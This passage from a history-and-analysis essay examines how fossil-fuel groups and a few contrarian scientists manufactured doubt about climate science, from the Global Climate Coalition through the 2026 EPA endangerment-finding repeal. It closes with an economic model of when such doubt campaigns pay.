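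The coalition also turned to a different audience. It doubted that lobbying the State Department would change the American position much, and thought it had 18 to 24 months to affect the important decisions. Members of Congress might have more influence on the administration, but no climate bill was pending, so the coalition would have to get them interested itself. It planned to pick no more than ten regions that mattered to key members, profile the employers and media there, and recruit local business leaders to meet editors, write to their representatives and sign opinion articles. Lawmakers would then hear about energy prices from constituents instead of lobbyists.

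The planners also wanted "highly credible" economists to sign articles and letters as third-party spokespersons, people who put an industry's case while appearing independent of it. Brulle cites the plan as evidence that the coalition paid these spokespersons. Payment is plausible, but the plan does not establish it, because the passages on these experts describe finding and recruiting them and don't mention fees. Recruiting local employers who feared higher energy bills was ordinary lobbying, since they had a real interest of their own.

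The sections on science are harder to defend. The planners made continued doubt an objective of the program, wanting the public to keep its "appreciation of the absence of scientific consensus." They also proposed telling people that there was no penalty for waiting until scientists could properly assess the effect of greenhouse gases, which they suggested might take at least a decade. But if the gases cause warming at all, waiting does carry a penalty, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The claim that the IPCC had reported no evidence directly linking human emissions to global temperatures was more defensible in July 1995, but it was out of date five months later, when the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate.

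### The memo and what happened to it

The coalition could consult its own experts on such claims through its Science and Technology Assessment Committee, which consisted largely of scientists and staff from utilities, coal groups and oil companies. Its co-chairmen were Porter Womeldorff of the utility Illinois Power and Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil. Womeldorff had identified topics that were "sources of the uncertainty" in climate science, such as computer models and changes in the sun, and arranged for members to write about them.

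In December 1995 Bernstein drafted a guide to the science for the coalition, *Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer*. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions on climate "is well established and cannot be denied" (quoted from the Climate Files archive page *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*). The last five pages dealt with "contrarian theories," alternative explanations from scientists who disputed the consensus. Bernstein thought these theories raised interesting questions but offered no convincing arguments against the standard account of greenhouse warming. He called the work of Richard Lindzen and Patrick Michaels, two of the best-known contrarian scientists, "not convincing."

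Brulle summarizes the draft as showing that virtually all the contrarian arguments were false and that human-driven climate change was "an established fact." Bernstein, who wrote the draft, more carefully called the *potential* impact of emissions well established and set out what remained uncertain. Given his draft, people could honestly disagree about how much warming had already occurred or would follow, but it would be hard to justify telling the public that the contrarians had offered a serious alternative.

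The committee discussed the draft in January 1996 at the Southern Company's office in Washington. Mobil, the petroleum institute, Duke Power, Western Fuels and other members sent representatives. The minutes, which Climate Files also holds, show that the committee removed the section on contrarian theories. According to the Climate Investigations Center, the approved version said that claims of a significant human impact on the climate so far seemed "unsubstantiated." This conflicted with the IPCC's new report, though it didn't strictly contradict Bernstein's sentence, which was about potential effects.

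Committees cut drafts for many reasons, including length, but this cut matters because of what the coalition published. In the month Bernstein wrote his draft, the coalition's public newsletter cited Lindzen and Michaels and told readers that "no credible scientific evidence" tied changes in the climate to human activity. Readers of the draft knew that the coalition's own expert had found the two scientists unpersuasive. The public did not see the draft for more than a decade, until lawsuits by car dealers and manufacturers against state limits on vehicle emissions made the committee's papers public.

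Andrew Revkin's April 2009 *New York Times* story on the primer needed a significant correction. Revkin had contrasted the primer with a public background paper in which the coalition disputed the role of greenhouse gases. The newspaper then learned of a later version of the paper, which the coalition distributed in 1998 and which may have existed in some form as early as 1995. In it, the coalition accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said that scientists disagreed about "the rate and magnitude" of the effect. Revkin told SEJournal that the correction invalidated his main example of public doublespeak but not his reporting on the removal of the passage about contrarians.

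The corrected record shows that the coalition sometimes told the public roughly what Bernstein had told its members about the greenhouse effect. But it left out his judgment of the contrarians and kept citing them. In this respect the coalition meets the third mark of a doubt campaign, a conflict between what sponsors know and what they tell the public. The evidence is more direct than comparing Exxon's memos with Mobil's advertisements, because one organization both commissioned the science and issued the publicity.

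### Hidden affiliations in 1996

The coalition and contrarian scientists responded to the IPCC report by attacking the integrity of Ben Santer, lead author of its key chapter. Governments meeting in Geneva in July 1996 endorsed the report anyway, and one IPCC official told an interviewer that the coalition's effort had been "totally ineffective."

At least 45 people connected with the coalition attended the Geneva meeting, but only 28 registered under its name. The other 17 wore the badges of eight other organizations. Some of this was normal, since an employee of a car company can honestly represent an international association of car makers. But all three members of the science committee who attended registered with other organizations, and the Climate Investigations Center found documents showing that people with different badges met afterward to share notes and draft language. A government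 delegate who counted the organizations would have overestimated how many independent groups agreed with the coalition.

In 1996, two Exxon scientists briefed the committee on how to respond to warnings that warming would spread disease. Their slides recommended finding scientific leaders with "diverse" views and stressing gaps in knowledge. The committee looked for a spokesman with "a medical degree and some reputation," then funded a paper by the American Council on Science and Health, a think tank that Mobil's foundation already supported. The committee also obtained editorial discretion over the final copy. In 1997 the council published a report on the same subject without disclosing any corporate funding. The descriptions match, but the Center found no document proving that this was the paper the coalition had paid for.

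### Byrd-Hagel

In Geneva, the Clinton administration called for legally binding emission limits on industrialized countries for the first time. Since the administration now supported binding limits, the coalition turned to the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. O'Keefe later said the coalition met with members of Congress every week. It also worked with Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, to gather support for a resolution on the coming treaty.

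The Senate passed it on July 25, 1997, by 95 votes to 0. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators advised the government not to sign any climate agreement that met either of two conditions:

- It set new limits for industrialized countries without also setting specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries "within the same compliance period."
- It "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States."

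Senators also asked for a detailed analysis of the costs of any treaty sent to them. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed negotiators that the Senate would almost certainly reject a treaty based on the Berlin Mandate. Senators would not accept the exemption that developing countries had won in 1995.

Senators did not dispute climate science in the resolution. They called the exemption "inconsistent with the need for global action on climate change" and "environmentally flawed," objections that a supporter of strong action could share. The 65 sponsors included 20 Democrats. Some doubt still entered the debate. On the day of the vote, one senator had an article by the contrarian physicist Fred Singer printed in the Congressional Record (1997). But the coalition won unanimous support for a resolution that senators could back without believing Singer.

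The margin is therefore a poor measure of how many senators doubted global warming. It is also a poor measure of the coalition's influence, because many senators from states with mines, car plants or heavy industry would have objected to the exemption without any lobbying.

### The $13 million campaign

In September 1997 the coalition and several trade associations set up the Global Climate Information Project, which ran a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *Global Warming Confusion* described the sponsors as a consortium of industry and labor groups. The firm that made the ads had also created "Harry and Louise," a fictional couple whose television conversations had helped turn the public against the Clintons' health care plan.

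The advertising slogan was "It's Not Global and It Won't Work." Other advertisements warned that Americans would pay 50 cents more for a gallon of gasoline. DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, a profile on a website critical of the industry, objects that no government had proposed a 50-cent tax. This is a weak rebuttal because a limit on emissions can raise fuel prices without a tax. Whether 50 cents was a reasonable estimate depends on economic studies that the coalition and its allies commissioned.

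The slogan was also partly true. Kyoto's limits would not be global, and cuts by industrialized countries alone would have slowed warming only a little. But the slogan left out why the limits were arranged this way, which was that rich countries had agreed to go first. These advertisements do not fit the definition of a doubt campaign well, because they attacked the treaty's cost and fairness instead of the evidence of harm. That autumn, Mobil was also using its own space in the *New York Times* to call the science too uncertain, so readers could see both arguments.

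DeSmog also repeats a newspaper's claim that the coalition spent the $13 million. The coalition's tax filings rule this out, because its total expenses for 1997 were a little over $2 million. Its recorded spending over eight years was less than the advertising campaign cost in a few months. Other members of the project must have paid for most of the campaign, but it is unclear which ones. The archive's page *1997 Newspaper Advertisements by ClimateFacts.org, Global Climate Coalition, trade associations and unions* attributes one advertisement, "Don't Risk Our Economic Future," to the coalition alone. Another advertisement listed trade associations and no lead organization.

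The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, required industrialized countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2012 and set no limits for developing ones. O'Keefe called the treaty "a terrible deal" and promised to defeat it. In 1998 the coalition and the information project tried to raise money for another campaign and largely failed. Most members thought the Byrd-Hagel resolution and the Republican majority would be enough to stop ratification. They were right, and Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate.

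### Why members left

BP left the coalition in October 1996, more than a year before Kyoto. BP's chief executive, John Browne, later said in a speech at Stanford University that companies should consider climate policy once they could no longer dismiss the link between greenhouse gases and warming, rather than wait for conclusive proof. Browne was rejecting the standard of certainty that the coalition had been asking governments to apply.

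The Climate Investigations Center counts nine companies that left the coalition between 1996 and 2000, including five oil companies. Environmental campaigners and shareholder resolutions had made membership embarrassing. In an internal document, the Association of International Automobile Manufacturers summed up the coalition's message as "there is no scientific basis for global warming" and considered moving to a rival group, the International Climate Change Partnership. The partnership's executive director, Kevin Fay, had directed the CFC industry's coalition when it accepted limits in 1986. A hearing record from the Congress in which the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution lists Fay as a witness for the partnership and O'Keefe as a witness for the Global Climate Coalition.

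Ford left the coalition in December 1999, saying that membership had become an obstacle to its environmental goals. The coalition blamed Ford's departure on misinformation from "fringe environmental groups." DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, the Southern Company and General Motors had also left by March 2000. In a 2001 report, Ford admitted that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s and said that it had since "started listening."

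DuPont made a similar break with the other CFC makers in 1986, but it did so while governments were still negotiating. Most of the exits from the coalition came at a much later stage. When companies left in the winter of 1999 to 2000, the treaty already seemed to have no chance in the Senate, and they said their position on Kyoto had not changed. A coalition official told an interviewer that many American firms had simply turned their attention elsewhere. BP's departure is the closest parallel to DuPont's, although BP had no substitute for oil ready to sell.

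In March 2000 the coalition stopped admitting individual companies and became an association of trade associations. A company could then publicly leave the coalition while its trade association remained a member.

### Credit for rejecting Kyoto

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. On June 20, State Department official Ken Brill sent talking points to Paula Dobriansky, the under secretary responsible for climate policy, for her meeting with the coalition the next day. The talking points, which appear in Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting*, include "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Brill also suggested asking members which international alternatives to Kyoto they would support.

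Brulle presents the line as an acknowledgment of the coalition's effectiveness, but the document is better evidence that the administration wanted the coalition's goodwill and its advice on what to do next. Officials write talking points like this to please their guests, and Brill wrote these three months after the decision. Bush also had his own reasons for the decision, including the Senate's vote. The administration's interest is still notable, because most of the coalition's best-known members had already left.

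The administration's public reasons closely matched the coalition's arguments. In Bonn that July, according to the U.S. State Department (2001), Dobriansky objected that the treaty's targets lacked a scientific basis and that developing countries were exempt. The scientific objection was narrower than the coalition's had been. An expert panel consulted by the White House had reaffirmed in June that human activity was warming the atmosphere. A government could accept that finding and still say that no one had derived a 5 percent cut from it.

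The coalition announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded. It said on its website that it had "served its purpose" and that the administration would soon adopt a policy based on new technology, an approach the coalition had favored over binding limits since the negotiations before Rio.

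## How did a small group of contrarian scientists gain so much influence?

The Global Climate Coalition kept citing contrarian scientists even though its own expert found them unconvincing. Members of Congress and newspaper editors cited them too. There were never many of these scientists. Five Americans, Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg, Robert Jastrow, Fred Singer and Patrick Michaels, did much of the arguing, and some of them had already taken part in the dispute over ozone.

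### Five men with real credentials

Seitz had the most distinguished résumé. He helped create the modern physics of solids in the 1930s and led the National Academy of Sciences from 1962 to 1969 and then Rockefeller University. Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography for two decades. Jastrow, an astrophysicist, founded the NASA institute where James Hansen later did his climate research. Singer, a physicist, proposed a way to measure ozone from satellites in the 1950s and was the first director of the national weather satellite service. Michaels was a generation younger and the only one to make his career in climatology. He taught at the University of Virginia and served as the state's climatologist.

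These five had all earned their standing as scientists, so LitCharts's description of the book's "merchants of doubt" as retired lobbyists who did no original research is wrong about them. But Seitz did no research on climate or ozone, and the others had mostly left research by the time they entered these disputes or, like Michaels, held a view that few colleagues shared. A reporter or a White House aide had little reason to notice the difference between a great physicist and an expert on the atmosphere.

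Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, in 1984 to defend President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against Soviet missiles that thousands of academic scientists had refused to work on. In 1989 the institute turned to global warming with a short report that blamed most of the past century's warming on the sun. As evidence, the founders used the part of a chart by Hansen that showed how poorly carbon dioxide alone matched the temperature record, and left out the panels where adding volcanoes and the sun gave a much better match. Nierenberg presented the findings at the White House, where officials took them seriously. Singer set up his own group, the Science and Environmental Policy Project, in 1990.

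### Conviction or money?

In *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway argue that political conviction drove Seitz, Singer, Nierenberg and Jastrow more than money did. All four were Cold Warriors who saw free markets as part of what they were defending. In this account, when the Soviet Union collapsed, they came to see environmentalism as the next threat to American liberty because its remedies required regulation.

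The range of subjects the group took on is the best evidence that opposition to regulation motivated them. Members disputed findings on acid rain, ozone, secondhand smoke and global warming. No scientific specialty covers all of those, but each finding gave governments a reason to regulate. Fred Singer, one of the members, came close to saying this himself in a 1989 *National Review* essay, where he suspected that some ozone campaigners wanted "to change our economic system."

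Money was still involved. From 1979 Seitz directed a program that distributed $45 million from the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds for medical research over six years. Some of it paid for good science, and one recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize. Mark Hertsgaard reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2006 that Seitz had earned about $585,000 from this work. Singer acknowledged a single unsolicited $10,000 grant from Exxon. Michaels, whom the thesis fits least well, guessed in a 2010 television interview that about 40 percent of his funding came from the oil industry. Conviction may explain why most of these men spoke out, but companies and conservative foundations funded many of the forums where they did so.

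The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed the Marshall Institute's founders, offers a different account. *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse* (Lahsen, 2008) suggests that they joined the backlash "to stem changing tides in science and society." Physicists had been the most admired scientists in postwar America, and the environmental movement questioned both their technology and their authority. This could explain why the founders distrusted climate modelers as well as regulators. The two accounts overlap, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would clearly distinguish them.

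Nierenberg's defenders object more strongly. Oreskes and Conway accuse him of shaping a 1983 Academy report on carbon dioxide, which he chaired, to make warming look manageable. His son Nicolas, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, replied in a 2010 article that the report reflected what its panel agreed on at the time. The historian Peder Anker, who praised *Merchants of Doubt* in the journal *Isis*, noted that the book sets merchants of truth against merchants of doubt. Nierenberg doesn't fit easily into either group, because he was partly right in 1983 and mostly wrong in 1989.

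Oreskes and Conway call the group's claims "politics camouflaged as science," partly because the men published mostly in newspapers, magazines and journals without peer review. Specialists could not make them answer objections there.

### Still fighting over ozone in 1995

Singer spent several years disputing the Ozone Trends Panel, whose 1988 findings preceded DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. Ozone rises and falls with the eleven-year solar cycle, and he argued that the panel's record was too short to separate a real decline from natural swings. The panel had adjusted for the solar cycle. If the sun had still caused the decline, ozone should have recovered as solar activity rose again at the end of the 1980s. Instead, in April 1991, the head of the EPA announced that satellite measurements showed ozone over the United States falling about twice as fast as scientists had thought.

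Singer's side got its most prominent platform after it had lost the argument. On September 20, 1995, a House science subcommittee under Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, held an ozone hearing called "Myths and Realities." Singer testified that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion or its consequences. Sallie Baliunas, an astrophysicist connected with the Marshall Institute, also appeared as a skeptic, and Robert Watson defended the mainstream findings. Two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, were promoting bills to repeal or postpone the American ban on CFC production. When a colleague asked Doolittle about peer-reviewed evidence, he said he would not get involved in that kind of "mumbo-jumbo."

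Three weeks later Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on ozone. Neither bill became law, and the ban took effect on schedule at the start of 1996. Seven years earlier, testimony like Singer's might have been useful to DuPont. By 1995 the big producers had substitutes to sell, so the skeptics had allies in Congress but not in the industry.

### The attack on Ben Santer

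In 1996 Seitz and Singer accused Ben Santer, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, of tampering with the IPCC's second report on climate change. Santer was the lead author of its chapter on detecting human influence on the climate.

Santer specialized in using patterns of temperature change to identify what caused it. Many things could raise the average temperature, but each changes the atmosphere in its own way. For example, extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, while a brighter sun should warm both. In the chapter, Santer and his coauthors compared observed patterns with the patterns that models predicted for each cause.

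In late November 1995, scientists and delegates from nearly 100 governments met in Madrid to agree on a summary of the report. They settled on wording that said the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate." Santer then revised his chapter in response to the discussion and to written comments from governments and reviewers. He also cut the summary at the end, because the chapter already had one at the beginning and no other chapter had two.

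The Global Climate Coalition compared the drafts and circulated an accusation of "scientific cleansing" in the spring of 1996. On June 12 Seitz took the charge to a much larger audience in a *Wall Street Journal* article, "A Major Deception on 'Global Warming.'" He said that someone had changed or deleted more than 15 sections after the scientists had accepted the text. One deleted sentence had said that no study had positively attributed the observed climate change to human causes. In more than 60 years in American science, he wrote, he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process."

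Seitz had not worked on the report, attended the Madrid meeting or seen the review comments. Santer pointed this out in a reply that 40 other scientists signed. The *Journal* published it on June 25 after cutting it heavily and removing the 40 names, so readers saw a little-known researcher defending himself against a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, and the leaders of its science group wrote that the panel's rules had required the revisions. The American Meteorological Society later printed the letters in full in its *Bulletin*, which few of the *Journal*'s readers would have seen.

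Singer joined in with a letter in July. He claimed that the chapter rested mainly on Santer's own unpublished work, although only a few of its more than 100 sources were Santer's.

The complaint about procedure had a little merit. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider found in a 2001 book chapter that Santer had done what the panel expected of him, but that its rules did not spell out how authors should handle changes at that late stage. The complaint about substance had no merit, because the published report still included long discussions of uncertainty, and its summary for policymakers said that scientists' ability to quantify the human influence was "currently limited."

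An accusation of misconduct suited Seitz better than a scientific argument would have. To challenge Santer's patterns, he would have needed to understand climate models, and specialists could have corrected him. Anyone could understand a charge that someone had secretly deleted sentences, and Seitz seemed well qualified to make it because he had run the Academy.

The attack did not persuade governments. At a conference in Geneva in July 1996, ministers issued a declaration endorsing the report as the most comprehensive and authoritative assessment available. Oil-exporting countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of the declaration, but the American delegation backed the science.

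Santer suffered personally. Physics Today's *climate scientists not cowed by relentless climate change deniers* reports that he once answered a late-night knock and found a dead rat on his doorstep. Parts of the public heard that he was a fraud, but LitCharts goes too far in saying that Seitz and Singer ruined his reputation. His standing among scientists rose, and he won a MacArthur fellowship in 1998 and joined the National Academy of Sciences in 2011.

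### The petroleum institute looks for new faces

In April 1998, a team of about a dozen people working with the American Petroleum Institute drafted a "Global Climate Science Communications" plan. The team included representatives of Exxon, Chevron, the Southern Company, the Marshall Institute and Singer's project. They wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science and this recognition became part of the "conventional wisdom."

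They proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists to speak to the media. The recruits would not have a long history in the climate debate and would add "new faces" to the scientists already speaking out. The planners budgeted $600,000 for the media campaign, not counting advertising, and another $5 million for a center that would supply material to the press, legislators and schools.

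The request for new faces suggests that the industry knew it was short of scientists to call on. Twenty years of research had produced few skeptics, and reporters had begun to ask the familiar ones about their funding. The plan is also unusually clear evidence of intent, because the planners chose the message before they chose the scientists to deliver it.

The *New York Times* reported the plan on April 26, before it had gone far. Industry officials told the paper that nobody had yet approved or funded it. Later grants to some of the think tanks involved resemble parts of the plan, but they are not evidence that anyone followed it.

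That spring, Seitz also wrote a cover letter for a petition urging the government to reject the Kyoto Protocol. Its organizers in Oregon mailed it to scientists with an article formatted like a paper from the Academy's journal. In a rare public statement, the Academy's council said it had nothing to do with the petition. More than 15,000 people signed anyway, most of them with no background in climate research. Although Seitz had left the Academy's presidency 29 years earlier, the title was still his most useful asset.

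### How large was the network?

A handful of scientists were heard so often because many organizations repeated their claims. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman (2008) examined 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that cast doubt on environmental problems. They found that about 92 percent had links to conservative think tanks through the author, the publisher or both.

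Robert Brulle, the historian of the Global Climate Coalition, mapped the organizations themselves. He took 12 major coalitions that opposed climate action between 1989 and 2015 and recorded who belonged to each. Roberts, in *Brown Climate and Development Lab brings new wave of climate change countermovement*, summarizes the results. More than 2,000 organizations took part, but only 179, fewer than one in eleven, belonged to two or more coalitions. Brulle treats these as the core of the opposition, and they fall into three blocs:

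- coal companies, railroads and electric utilities
- the oil and gas industry
- the conservative movement, including the think tanks that employed or published the contrarian scientists

The coalitions grew when climate action looked likely, such as before Kyoto in 1997, during the Senate debates of 2003 and 2004, and before the 2008 election. Many disbanded after Republicans won the House in 2010 and the threat of legislation receded. That timing fits a movement that responded more to regulation than to scientific findings. But shared membership shows only that two organizations joined the same coalition, not that they coordinated. Membership counts also give equal weight to the petroleum institute and a local chamber of commerce that lent its name to a letter.

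For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), the sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts, more than 39 million words, that 164 organizations skeptical of climate action produced between 1993 and 2013. He used software to sort the texts into themes by the words that tend to occur together, and compared organizations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with those that had not. The funded groups were more likely to produce polarizing texts and emphasized different themes, such as the benefits of carbon dioxide.

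Farrell's results do not show whether the funding or the message came first. A company might pay a think tank to change its message, or fund one whose message it already liked. The funder still has influence in the second case, because a group with money can publish more and last longer, but nobody has to say anything they do not believe. This second case is consistent with what Oreskes and Conway argue about Seitz and his colleagues.

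### The Energy Department's five scientists

In 1989 the White House welcomed a report from the Marshall Institute, and in 2025 another sympathetic administration asked a few credentialed skeptics for one. Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former oilfield services executive, chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Most had stronger climate credentials than Seitz. Christy and Spencer built one of the main satellite temperature records, and Curry had run a university department of atmospheric science. Koonin is a physicist who served in the Obama administration's energy department, and McKitrick is an economist.

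In their July 2025 report, the five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming would probably do less economic damage than most people believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also argued that American policy would have too small an effect on the global climate to detect.

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, organized a 450-page response by 85 climate scientists. They found that the five had quoted research selectively, left out contrary results and made simple errors. Separately, 114 public health researchers wrote a rebuttal, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision to Rescind EPA*. That September the National Academy of Sciences, which Seitz had once led, concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond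 scientific dispute."

One complaint came from Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington whose work the five had cited. She said they correctly reported her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide but ignored the rest of it. At double the carbon dioxide, wheat and rice contained about 10 percent less protein, 30 percent less of the B vitamins and 5 percent less of other micronutrients. The coal industry's 1992 video about a greener planet had also presented the faster growth without the loss of nutrients.

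Dessler calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda," but the evidence doesn't go that far. A government department commissioned the report, its authors signed it, and no one has shown that companies paid for it. There is better evidence of secrecy. On January 30, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

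### Why the EPA dropped the report

The report mattered because the EPA was preparing to withdraw its 2009 "endangerment finding," which formally concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This finding is the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles, and similar findings support the limits on power plants and oil and gas facilities. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, when the EPA proposed the withdrawal in August 2025, it argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over global pollution, that emissions from new American vehicles were too small to endanger anyone, that regulating them was costly and futile, and that the science was too uncertain. It relied on the five scientists for the last argument.

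The EPA had dropped the argument about uncertain science by the time it published the final repeal on February 18, 2026. In a footnote, the agency said it "is not relying" on the report "for any aspect of this final action," citing concerns raised in public comments. Dessler thinks the agency knew it could not defend the report in court.

The administration also had a better reason to prefer the legal argument. A later administration could reverse a scientific judgment by pointing to new evidence. But if the courts agreed that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, no future administration could regulate them under that law, however strong the evidence became.

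The contrarians' main contribution since 1989 had been uncertainty, but the government set that argument aside just as it was delivering the outcome they wanted. In the inequality p × H > C, the EPA stopped disputing p and argued instead that H was close to zero for its own rules. The five scientists may still have influenced the result. The states and environmental groups challenging the repeal argue that the agency's "futility" claim rested on the scientists' report at the proposal stage, and that the EPA then replaced the report with a new analysis that the public never had a chance to review. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes this argument from the challengers' July 29 motion and dismisses it as trivial.

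The repeal of the endangerment finding has been in force since April 20, 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Twenty-four states, along with cities, counties, health groups and an electric vehicle association, have asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn it. In mid-August the court had not set a schedule for arguments on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal.

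On September 14, the EPA also repealed most of the 2024 limits on power plants' carbon emissions and proposed to withdraw all remaining limits. The EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion and describes the benefits of the remaining rules as "virtually" nil. Gross (2026), in *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant*, reports that the agency now argues power plants' greenhouse gases do not contribute to dangerous air pollution.

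That position is in tension with the administration's argument in *Suncor v. Boulder* that the EPA, not the states, is the country's main regulator of these gases. In a brief to the Supreme Court, government lawyers pointed out that the EPA had not repealed its findings for power plants. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, suggested that the agency might delay its power plant proposal until after the October 5 argument, but the EPA published it three weeks before the argument.

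The five scientists' report is still being cited after its role in the repeal. In February 2026, officials in Florida used it to question spending on what they called the "so-called climate crisis" (Aton and Waldman, 2026, *Florida DOGE embraces Trump’s disputed climate report*). The Energy Department has disbanded the group, but one of its members told Dessler that a revised version answering the critics exists. Dessler (2026), in *The Fix Is Still In*, says that scientists will dismiss it unless an independent editor has checked the answers to each criticism. The IPCC has appointed editors to do this for every chapter since its third report, the first after the attack on Santer.

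## When does it pay an industry to manufacture doubt?

DuPont dropped its opposition to a CFC phase-out within three weeks in March 1988. Think tanks that took money from fossil fuel companies kept questioning climate science long after the IPCC had reported a human influence on the climate. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models that suggest why some doubt campaigns end suddenly and others persist. A model can show that a tactic would work under stated assumptions, but not that a particular company chose the tactic for that reason, so its predictions need checking against the historical record.

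### Buying down the public's belief

In the model that the economists Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset (2018) present in *Manufacturing doubt*, an industry buys doubt as it would buy anything else, comparing the cost with the return. Scientists run experiments to find out whether an activity is harmful, and each experiment gives the right answer with probability P, which is more than one half. After weighing the results, they believe with probability p that the activity is harmful. The industry can pay for reports that say it is harmless. Citizens don't know where the reports come from, so they treat each one as another honest experiment. After m reports, they believe in the harm with probability

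q = p / (p + (1 − p)w^(−m)), where w = (1 − P)/P

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It is easier to follow in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report multiplies the odds of harm by w. If P is 0.647, w is about 0.55, so each report cuts the odds nearly in half. Suppose scientists think harm is 90 percent likely, or odds of 9 to 1. One report lowers citizens' odds to about 4.9 to 1, or 83 percent, and a second lowers them to 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent.

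In Bramoullé and Orset's model, a "populist" government sets the pollution limit by weighing the industry's profits against the harm that citizens expect, not the harm that scientists expect. In the inequality p × H > C, it replaces p, the scientists' probability of harm, with q, the citizens'. A lower q means a looser limit and higher profits, so the industry buys reports that lower q as long as the extra profit exceeds their cost.

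The working paper version, *Manufacturing Doubt* (2015), includes a numerical example with P at 0.647. Without regulation the industry would earn 100 units of profit, and each report costs 5. The industry does best by holding citizens' belief at 0.3. The table shows the industry's profits, calculated from these values. The model treats reports as a continuous quantity, so 1.4 reports means a slightly larger campaign than one report.

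| Scientists' belief | Reports needed to hold citizens at 0.3 | Cost of reports | Profit after paying for them | Profit with no campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| 0.70 | 2.8 | 14.0 | 79.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.90 | 5.0 | 25.1 | 68.1 | 61.5 |
| 0.97 | 7.1 | 35.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| 0.98 | 7.8 | 39.1 | 54.1 | 56.7 |

The industry's target for citizens' belief stays at 0.3 whatever scientists think, because profit depends only on what citizens believe and the effect of one more report depends only on their current belief. At 0.3, another report would cost as much as it earned. If scientists themselves put the probability below 0.3, the industry buys no reports.

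When scientists' belief reaches about 0.97, the industry stops its campaign completely instead of cutting back. Citizens who are nearly certain hardly react to the first few industry reports. Starting from 0.97, the first report lowers their belief only to 0.95, while the sixth lowers it from 0.61 to 0.46. A small campaign therefore wastes money, so once a full campaign no longer pays, the industry does best to run none. Citizens' belief then jumps from 0.3 to 0.97, although scientists may have learned very little in the meantime.

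More reliable experiments help scientists learn faster, but they can also make the problem worse, because citizens give each industry report more credit. With P at 0.611, the industry in the example aims for 0.4 and gives up at 0.87. When P rises to 0.647, it aims for 0.3 and doesn't give up until 0.97.

The 2018 article also compares a tax on emissions with a direct limit, and identifies a condition under which the industry campaigns harder against the tax. Both policies make firms cut emissions, but a tax also charges them for what they still emit, so they have more to gain by persuading citizens that the harm is small.

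The argument assumes that citizens do not see through the reports. In a book chapter with the same title, Bramoullé and Orset (2020) list tactics that would keep them from doing so, including ghostwriting scientific articles and placing experts on advisory panels while hiding the industry's involvement. Because people discount what a company says about its own product, the model overstates the effect of an advertisement with a company's name on it. It is more realistic for a report from an institute that appears independent.

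### Why a government might not want the research

Scientists could settle the matter sooner with more experiments, but someone has to pay for them. A government guided by scientists' beliefs would fund the most research when scientists were evenly divided and little or none when they were nearly sure.

The populist government, by contrast, measures its success by the welfare citizens think they have, so it prefers them calm even when they have good reason to worry. In the example, if scientists initially think harm is 50 to 70 percent likely, this government funds less research than would be ideal, because more evidence might push scientists past the point where the industry gives up, and citizens would then become alarmed.

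A government that wants citizens to worry as little as possible can also fund too much research. In the version of the example where the industry gives up at 0.87, suppose scientists start at 0.9, so nobody is campaigning and citizens are worried. A few experiments might by chance point the other way and bring scientists back into the range where a campaign pays. If experiments cost little, the government would fund four.

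Bramoullé and Orset compare this with an independent agency, similar to the US National Science Foundation, that sets the research budget based on what scientists believe while the government still regulates based on what citizens believe. The agency can never do worse than the government, because both face the same regulation and the agency picks the budget that actually benefits people most under it.

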